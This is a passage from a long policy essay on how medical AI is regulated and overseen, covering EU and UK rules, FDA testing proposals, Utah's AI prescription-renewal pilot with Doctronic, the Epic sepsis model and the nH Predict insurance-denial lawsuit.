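The EU regulates medical AI under two laws. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation, usually requires a company to have its software assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government, before it can put a CE mark on the software and sell it across the EU. The EU has no close equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions normally falls into at least the second-lowest risk class, and into the highest if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that reaches American doctors without any review may therefore need an outside assessment in Europe.

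The second law is the AI Act, which classes AI devices that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk. Its duties for high-risk systems cover matters such as the quality of training data, record-keeping and human oversight, but had not yet begun to apply to medical devices in late 2026. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the Act.

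The law requires developers to make real oversight possible, which is more demanding than a rule that a doctor must sign each order. But a hospital could comply and still have doctors who overrule the software in the wrong cases.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Since 2024 it has run AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which it works with developers on problems that existing rules handle badly. In September 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on new rules for AI in healthcare. Its members include clinicians, patient representatives and technology companies, so it can consider whether hospitals could do the monitoring that a regulator might require.

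The World Health Organization advises governments but cannot authorise devices. Its 2021 guidance on AI ethics includes the principle that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. In later guidance on large generative models, it recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve those used in health care, and that independent parties audit them after release. The audit recommendation is more useful than the principle of human control for judging a verdict, because an audit can show how often the software is right.

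### Whether a doctor's exam suits a machine

If nobody can test every input, a regulator has to generalise from a sample, and patients accept this when they trust a newly qualified doctor. In some ways software is easier to test than a doctor. An examiner can give it thousands of cases overnight, ask each question in ten different ways, and repeat the whole exam after an update. Shadow deployment also allows testing on real patients' cases without affecting their care, which is safer than letting a medical student practise on them.

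An exam predicts how a doctor will practise partly because examiners already know a lot about what people can do. A candidate who can explain a rare kidney disorder will almost certainly notice that a patient is in pain. Nobody has established that a language model's success on hard questions predicts its success on easy tasks. In the British study by Bean and colleagues, the models scored highly on written scenarios, but their scores were a poor guide to how well members of the public did when they consulted the models.

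Public exam questions are also a problem, because a model may have been trained on them. Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges this. The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The FDA is also considering whether independent third parties could run parts of the assessment, according to Arnold & Porter.

Scale makes a bigger difference. Suppose a doctor makes a dangerous mistake in one consultation in 1,000. If she sees 4,000 patients a year, she makes about four such mistakes, and her colleagues make different ones. Software with the same error rate and five million consultations a year makes 5,000, and many could be the same mistake repeated. An examiner would need about 3,000 representative cases without a dangerous error to be 95 percent confident that the software's error rate is below one in 1,000. No doctor's exam comes close to establishing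 this, but it doesn't need to, because one doctor can harm only a limited number of people before somebody notices.

This affects whether regulators should accept more uncertainty before authorisation. Innolitics argues that they should, because a study before launch tests one version in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm expects the change to save its clients money, but the argument has merit, particularly for software that changes often. Lenz recalls that the FDA accepted the principle in earlier guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to apply it.

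Monitoring can also detect less than people expect. Suppose clinicians review 100 randomly chosen conversations a month, and an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 1 to 2 percent. They would find two or more errors in about 60 percent of months after the update, but also in about 26 percent of months before it, so one such month would be weak evidence that the error rate had risen. If they reviewed 2,000 conversations a month, they would expect about 20 errors before the update and 40 after it, a difference that is easy to detect. Reviewing that many would take a lot of clinicians' time, and they may still miss errors that come from something the patient never mentioned.

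So the trade is reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse, as with advice about poison ivy, and when the company has paid for enough review to find them. It is a bad trade for software that orders clot-dissolving drugs, because those drugs can cause fatal bleeding and monitoring would reveal an error only after a patient had received them.

The Chamber of Commerce makes a related criticism of the exam analogy. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions, because the word "competency" implies a general ability that the tests can't establish. This seems right, and the FDA could accept it and keep its proposals, since it already plans to match benchmarks to a device's intended use. The FDA was able to authorise IDx-DR based on results from 819 people because the software answers one question with one camera. A company that wants authorisation for a general primary care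 chatbot should have to show separate results for each important task, such as recognising emergencies, adjusting doses and advising pregnant women, because a good average could hide a dangerous weakness in one of them. The FDA could then limit the intended use to the tasks the chatbot had passed.

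## Professional bodies, licensing and the Utah prescription pilot

In the United States, a doctor who has passed her exams still needs a state licence to treat patients. State and federal laws also limit prescribing to licensed professionals, so even a chatbot that passed every FDA test would need a state's permission to prescribe. Utah gave a company that permission in October 2025 without consulting the state's medical licensing board, which later asked the state to stop the pilot.

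### What the professional bodies want

In most US states, a medical board licenses doctors, investigates complaints and can restrict or withdraw a licence. Colleges, such as the American College of Physicians (ACP) for internists, write guidelines on good care. Associations, such as the AMA, speak for their members. The roles of colleges and associations overlap, since the ACP also lobbies. In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors for the whole country and sets the standards they must meet.

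Because an association's duty is to its members, it is fair to ask how much of the AMA's argument for keeping doctors in charge is about patients. But medical boards, whose duty is to the public, hold much the same view as the associations. In a 2024 policy paper, the ACP argued that AI should support doctors' reasoning and decisions, not replace them. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards, advised that year that a physician who uses AI is responsible for the result and should be able to justify her decision, whether or not she followed the software. The GMC also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI.

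These positions suit decision support, where a doctor makes each decision and can explain it. They give little guidance on software that acts alone, except that nobody should use it. John Whyte of the AMA has gone a little further. HealthDay reports that he thinks AI tools practising medicine on their own should "be held to very high standards, just as humans are", and doesn't think they can meet them. Better evidence could answer his objection, but not the objection that only a person should ever prescribe.

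### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives chosen rules for a limited, monitored trial. The state's Division of Professional Licensing must also sign any waiver of a medical rule. In October 2025 both agencies signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a startup that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the trial on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, describing it as the first state-approved programme to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

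A patient who wants a renewal pays $4. She first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software matches her name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the network has a newer prescription with a different dose, the software sends the case to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

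To make this legal, the licensing division agreed not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's software authorises a renewal. It relaxed some telehealth rules, so the software doesn't have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. Patients kept their right to sue.

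The protection for the named physician makes the state's public assurances less convincing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each company employs a physician whose name appears on the refills, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But the division has promised not to enforce some of those standards against her for lending her name, so it could not take away her licence for that, though a patient could still sue her. Once the software sends renewals without prior review, she won't have seen the case either, so her name will mainly give the pharmacist a contact.

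The agreement called for less physician review as the trial went on. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The agreement listed measures of success, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no numerical targets for Doctronic to meet.

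The list of about 190 drugs included common tablets for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression. It also included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the steroid prednisone and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Another drug on the list was a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the state told the public that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances".

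Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by both founders. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The patients had new complaints, but a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment is still right, so the study is weak evidence about renewals. Agreement with doctors also can't show that the AI is safer than they are, but Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

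### The board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of it only after the system went live. Doctronic had described the trial in its proposal as an opportunity for the board to learn from experience and write suitable policies, which makes the failure to tell the board harder to excuse.

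The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose and confirm that the medicine still works. Without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal. A clinician then works out whether the drug is causing it.

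The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it had written the letter outside a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

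This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because stopping a trial in which doctors approved every renewal would have protected few patients. It is weaker on the board's main concern that software would renew prescriptions without a clinician's assessment, which the state planned to allow if the early results were good.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted the software to have a patient's full medical record before it renewed a prescription. The office replied that ordinary renewals often happen without one. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each one, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission.

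So the board described how clinicians ought to renew a prescription, while the AI office described how they often do. Comparing the software with what clinicians actually do is the right way to decide whether patients would be worse off with it. But the office admitted that there are few precise data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, and that a patient's earlier test results matter most in long-term illness, which the trial was meant for. An emergency refill also differs from a routine renewal, because it only supplies the patient until someone can reach the prescriber.

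### What the figures show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises five months of results released by the state. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. They thought 69 percent of the AI's referrals were appropriate and 31 percent were overcautious.

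Out of 1,000 such cases, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. A physician would approve about 655 of these and hold back about 65. The AI would refer the other 280 cases, about 87 of them unnecessarily. If nobody reviewed the AI's recommendations in advance, those 65 patients would get their drugs before anyone had asked for the missing information. Most would probably come to no harm. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, states that none of the disagreements Doctronic analysed during the first three months was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

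The 91 percent figure has two weaknesses as evidence of safety. Physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing a question it should have asked. They could agree with a renewal for a patient with an unrecorded tremor. The trial's design also made Doctronic's own physicians the reviewers. They may have been scrupulous, but the company needed their agreement before it could move to a stage with less review.

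Doctronic's public figures are better than the state's. The company claims 97 percent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). It may be counting a different period or a different kind of agreement. The post also cites state records, obtained by journalists, of 2,317 refill requests between January and September, fewer than 600 of which the AI completed. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72 percent of all requests, it would have made about 1,670 such recommendations. Many requests probably ended before the AI reached a recommendation, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient couldn't prove her identity.

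According to the state's status report, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months. That is only mildly reassuring because there were so few renewals. If 250 renewals pass without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. The AI office admitted that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards would protect typical users.

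An independent evaluation had begun by the time Utah officials prepared *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the board. The slides also list outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the trial. Independent reviewers could question some of the patients directly, which would show what the AI fails to ask about.

### What the state changed

Clinical experts reviewed the drug list before launch and removed several riskier drugs, but left flecainide and butalbital on it. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause fatal ones in people with damaged hearts. The state removed both drugs after members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the list.

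The AI office's May memo also proposed new conditions for other drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, planned surgery and other medicines, and refer anyone with a worrying answer to a physician. Patients on blood thinners would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the office wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

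These conditions are sensible, but they undermine one of the memo's reasons for not requiring patients to share their full medical records. The office decided that Doctronic should only encourage sharing, partly because the drugs for which records matter most were supposedly off the list already. It then asked for laboratory results before patients could get several drugs still on the list.

The state also changed the rule for reducing review. Under the original agreement, 250 patients renewing blood pressure tablets could have been enough for the software to start renewing blood thinners without prior review. Under the new rule, each group of drugs needs its own 250 renewals and the AI office's approval. The office also wanted a rewrite of Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denied liability for malpractice.

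The licensing board also gained a larger role and set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals. The acne company Nolla met the board before its trial began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of its prescriptions, HealthDay reports. According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must identify every patient who isn't qualified for the drug. Setting a pass mark is a clear improvement on the Doctronic agreement, though a test on 100 patients is small. An AI that physicians would agree with 92 percent of the time in the long run would still have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

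In October the state approved another company, August AI, to renew prescriptions and brought in outside evaluators, as Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that the AI office published on 24 November. Under the bill, a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the output for the individual patient before it reached her and had the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or approval by someone with too little time to judge wouldn't count. Software that acts without a meaningful review could operate only under a sandbox agreement.

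The draft is more candid than the state's April letter, in which officials described random sampling as "continued clinical oversight". Sampling can show how often the software makes mistakes, but it doesn't protect a patient whose renewal isn't sampled or is found to be wrong a month later.

### Whether the renewals had become automatic

Utah's AI was not renewing prescriptions without doctors in January, although some news reports gave that impression. Fully automatic renewals were very unlikely even by December 2026. In July a physician was still reviewing every order, but Doctronic expected to switch to automatic refills soon, according to Perrone (2026) in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*.

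The number of renewals is the best evidence for the following months. In each group of drugs, physicians must check the first 250 renewals before they go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterward. Only then can physicians check just a sample. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals across all groups by the end of September. At that pace, the total would have been about 730 by the end of November, so no group could have reached 1,250. At most two groups could have reached 250, the point at which the AI office could approve sending renewals to pharmacies before a physician checked them. The available state documents don't record such an approval.

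The original agreement expired in October 2026, and an extension required a new decision by the AI office. Nonalgorithmic described the trial as still running on 1 December, so the office had presumably extended it.

### Whether the profession should have a veto

The Utah board could only advise. If it had been able to veto the trial, the state would have had to persuade it or change the plan. One reason to give a board a veto is that clinicians know things other officials don't. Board members recognised a danger involving flecainide that the state's own review had missed. Perrone reports that the five-member board then overseeing the trial consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors. A licensing board also has a duty to protect the public, and a government can easily ignore advice it doesn't have to follow. Utah officials launched the trial without asking for the licensing board's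 advice.

The argument about knowledge is a better case for consulting the board than for giving it a veto. The state removed flecainide after board members objected, though they could not force it to. Timing is a stronger reason for a veto, because the drug stayed on the list for months after the launch. If the board could have required changes before the launch, no patient would have had flecainide renewed through the system.

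The main argument against a veto is that doctors have an interest in protecting their own work. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. Many dentists earned money from whitening teeth and complained to the board when non-dentists began offering it for less. Most complaints were about low prices, not harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and non-dentists left the market.

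The board claimed that, as a state agency, it was immune from antitrust law. The court ruled that a board controlled by people who work in the trade it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not work in the trade, and must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto or change them.

All 11 people who signed the Utah letter were physicians or physician assistants, so they had a similar interest, though probably a weak one. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without a visit, so few would lose much income if software took over the task, and many find it tedious. The interest would be much stronger for software that diagnoses patients or manages diabetes, because it could replace visits that doctors charge for. A professional interest also doesn't make a clinical objection false, since a drug like flecainide is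 dangerous for some patients regardless of who objects to it.

The other parties are not neutral either. Doctronic earns money from renewals. The state told the board that it had no financial interest in any company, but one of the AI office's three official aims is to foster innovation. The office may also find it hard to admit that a trial it launched should stop.

A veto would most hurt patients who have no doctor. By one estimate in the AI office's memo, 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40 percent of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That number is a poor guide to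 the trial's benefit, because cost, forgetfulness and side effects also keep people from taking their medicines, and faster renewals wouldn't help with any of these.

A veto on this trial would also have cost many patients only a modest amount. Doctronic offers a video visit with a doctor for $39. Someone who used it to renew one drug every 90 days would pay about $140 a year more than with the AI. That could make a poor patient stop taking her tablets, but it is a much smaller loss than having no way to renew them.

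An absolute veto therefore seems too strong, and it would conflict with the reasoning in the dental case. A better rule would let the board delay a trial or remove a drug from the list for a fixed period, provided it published its clinical grounds. An official from outside the profession could then overrule the board, but would also have to publish reasons. Under this rule, the Utah board could have kept flecainide off the list from the start without stopping anyone from renewing a blood pressure tablet. The board would have had trouble stating a clinical ground if its real objection was to losing work.

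### Licensing software the way states license doctors

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that". Perrone reports that Bressman and other experts aren't opposed to AI prescribing. They object that Doctronic's software did not have to meet a standard comparable to the years of training and tests doctors go through before they get a licence.

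Utah denies that it has licensed any AI company to practise a profession. This is legally correct, since an agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks, and the AI office can end it at any time. But Bressman is right about the effect, because if prescription renewals became fully automatic, the software would be doing something that otherwise requires a licence.

Officials have since suggested to the board that Utah might license AI openly. Under this model, one of four in the state's slides, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, much as it might under its competency proposals. The state would then monitor the software's work during a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce standards afterwards. Utah's trials already resemble the residency, with close review at first and less as the software performs well. In another model,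 AI would always work under a physician's oversight. The other two rely on clinical trials or on monitoring the software throughout its life.

A licensing system could at least clarify which agency is responsible for what. When Utah's trial began, the FDA declined to comment, saying the issue was outside its purview. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, said there are now devices "purporting to practice medicine", according to Becker's Hospital Review. He preferred to deal with the state's authority and let the FDA work out its own.

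Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would allow AI to count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if a state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. The bill leaves open what a state should require before authorising AI to prescribe. A state could use Utah's model or waive its licensing law for any product the FDA had authorised. In November 2026, Holland & Knight still listed the federal prescription requirement among the rules that Utah can't waive.

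At the start of 2026, Doctronic's founders were in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Illinois, by contrast, forbids companies to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional, and California bars AI products from implying that a licensed person is providing the care. On 1 May, Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint over an AI chatbot. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes the complaint as the first action of its kind by a state medical board. A board can therefore act against software it never licensed, but usually only after the public has started using it.

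### What a licence would cover

A state grants a medical licence to one person, whom it tests once and then relies on to remain roughly the same doctor, with more experience, but a company can replace its software overnight and keep the product's name. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar, has warned in connection with Utah that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny.

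Suppose a state licenses a refill system after a residency of 1,250 renewals, and the company then switches to a new language model. If the licence covers the product whichever model it uses, the new version can treat patients because an older version passed the tests. If the licence covers only the tested version, the company has to repeat the residency, which would take about 19 months at the pace of Utah's trial. By then, the company would probably want to change the model again.

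A reasonable compromise would be to run the new version on the old cases and have physicians review every case where its answer changed. If the changes were few and harmless, a short period of supervision might be enough. Old cases can't test everything, though, because they contain only the answers to questions the old version asked. A new version that no longer asked about bleeding would still look safe if the answer was already in the file.

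Software can be copied to serve far more patients than one doctor, which makes it harder to suspend. If a state suspends a doctor with 2,000 patients, her colleagues can usually take them on, but suspending software with 200,000 patients may leave them all needing a doctor in the same week. Because suspension would itself cause harm, officials might accept a fault in the software that they would never accept in one doctor. They could avoid this by requiring the company to keep an earlier approved version ready, or enough physicians to take over. Copying also makes faults easier to correct. A company that corrects its software corrects every copy, whereas disciplining one doctor for missing drug interactions may not stop other doctors from missing them.

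A doctor's licence also lets her practise almost any kind of medicine, and the state trusts her to recognise cases that are beyond her. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can reliably recognise such cases, so giving one a general medical licence would be a mistake even if it renewed prescriptions perfectly. Utah's narrow permission for named tasks suits software better, and the state would improve it by also specifying the software version.

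The company should hold the permission, whatever it is called, because the threat of suspension can influence only the people who decide how to test the software, when to update it and how many physicians to employ.

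## Hospitals, developers and insurers: who controls the system and who pays for its errors

A doctor may have the final say over an AI system's advice, but she usually doesn't control which product her hospital buys, how high a score must be to trigger an alert, or when the maker changes the software. Those choices determine which patients the software warns her about.

### The Epic sepsis model

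Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many US hospitals, built a model that scores patients for sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which about 843, or one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Only 183 of its correct flags were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

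Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A randomised trial of 598 patients at a Cleveland emergency department gives this objection some support. The hospital sent the model's alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients with alerts got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner than those without. But if a product works only after careful tuning, a buyer can learn very little from the developer's own accuracy figures.

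In 2022 Epic revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and to rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A 2024 Michigan study shows why the antibiotic orders mattered. The older model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 53 percent of the time when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Its scores largely reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. These results don't show how well the revised model works, and no single figure can if each hospital trains its own version.

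Epic chose how its model defines sepsis and which inputs it uses, and each hospital chose the score that triggers an alert. If a hospital sends alerts at 6, a doctor whose patient scores 5 never sees the model's verdict and can't overrule it. A committee at Michigan's hospital had the power to switch the alerts off, and did so in April 2020, when the arrival of Covid patients caused too many false alarms. That decision was probably more important as supervision than any single doctor's decision to ignore an alert.

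### What hospitals have to check, and what it costs

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on using AI. They asked hospitals to set up a formal governance structure, protect patients' data, check tools for risk and bias before using them, monitor them afterwards, train staff, and report safety incidents confidentially. They also asked hospitals to tell patients when AI directly affects their care and, where relevant, ask for consent.

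The guidance was voluntary, but hospitals take the Joint Commission seriously because accreditation is the usual way to qualify for Medicare payments. Glenn Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that the recommendations were "pretty good" but probably infeasible for many hospitals. People at large hospital systems had told him that properly vetting one complex algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000, and most US hospitals are small community hospitals. If they can't afford to check AI, they must either go without it or use it unchecked. Patients in Boston would then benefit from software trained partly on the records of patients elsewhere who will never benefit from it themselves.

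The objection is strong against a full evaluation but weaker against a basic one. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would have about 133 cases. If it ran the model silently for a year and the model caught a third of them, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true share was between 25 and 41 percent. That would be enough to show that the model misses most cases, although someone would still have to read the records to find out who had sepsis.

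Cohen also complains that hospitals repeat each other's work. If 100 hospitals each spend $400,000 vetting the same product, the total is $40 million, and much of what they learn is the same. The Biden administration favoured "assurance labs", private organisations that would test algorithms to agreed standards for many hospitals. The Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes the idea. Hospitals and medical groups have told the FDA that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring AI devices, MedTech Dive reports. A manufacturer can test its model more cheaply than 100 customers can, but it can't see whether a particular ward has enough nurses to respond to the alerts.

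### A prediction that allegedly became a limit

Health insurers also use software to make predictions about patients, and an insurer can stop paying for care that a doctor still thinks is necessary. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to government-run Medicare.

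Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used an AI model in place of medical professionals to override patients' doctors, knowing that the model had a 90 percent error rate.

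The 90 percent is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a reviewer reversed, so it isn't the model's error rate. Patients who appeal are likely to have better cases than those who don't. According to the suit, only 0.2 percent of patients appeal, but Healthcare Dive traces that figure to an analysis by the health research group KFF of 2021 denials under Affordable Care Act plans, not Medicare Advantage. HEALTH CARE un-covered has more relevant numbers for 2023. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests that year, patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 100 denials, about ten were reversed, two were upheld, and 88 were never appealed, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 10 to 98 percent. Even 10 percent would mean more than 300,000 wrong denials in a year.

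The more damaging allegation is that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it could face discipline. The newsletter cites internal company documents for this. For a single 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. Such a target could still give staff a reason to end one patient's stay early to offset another's that had run long.

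UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage, but only the roughly 122 physicians whom naviHealth employs as medical directors can deny it. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

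Even if all of this is true, the prediction could still have great influence. The same memorandum acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be there. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. So even if a physician makes every denial, the software can help determine when a patient's coverage comes into question, and an earlier review gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying.

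The court could rule for either side without deciding whether nH Predict is accurate. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because they depend on the insurer's documents (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In those documents, the insurer promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

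In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how an internal AI Review Board oversaw it, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) also covers how coordinators were evaluated, paid and disciplined, which should help show whether the alleged target was real. But the company does not have to disclose the model's source code, data or rules, because the judge did not think them relevant to a contract claim.

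By autumn 2026 the court had neither certified a class nor ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promises. UnitedHealth denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The court had also allowed it to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which can prevent damages that would in effect change a price filed with a federal regulator. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to request class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because in September the judge extended an earlier deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

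### Rules on automated denials

California responded with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. When an insurer uses AI to judge whether care is medically necessary, the software must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely only on group data. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, since federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

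The federal rules are similar. Since 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow the coverage criteria of ordinary Medicare and base each decision on the individual patient, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial on medical grounds before it is issued. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that insurers may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but they can't end coverage on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. In February 2026 the American Hospital Association still wanted more openness about insurers' algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*. Its members lose money when insurers refuse to pay, but patients have the same interest in knowing about the algorithms.

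Both sets of rules specify who must make a denial. UnitedHealth says its physicians already made every one, so the rules would change little if the problem was a staff target or the timing of reviews. A regulator could instead compare when payments stopped with when the system predicted they would. Patients recover at different speeds, so their actual stays should vary around the predictions. If an insurer nearly always stopped paying close to the predicted day, that would be good evidence that staff were treating the prediction as a limit, even if physicians made the denials.

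### Whom an injured patient can sue

Suppose a man with early sepsis scores 5 in a hospital that sends alerts only for scores of 6 or higher. The doctor gets no alert and sends him home, and he later loses a leg. In the United States, he could bring three kinds of claim, mostly under state law.

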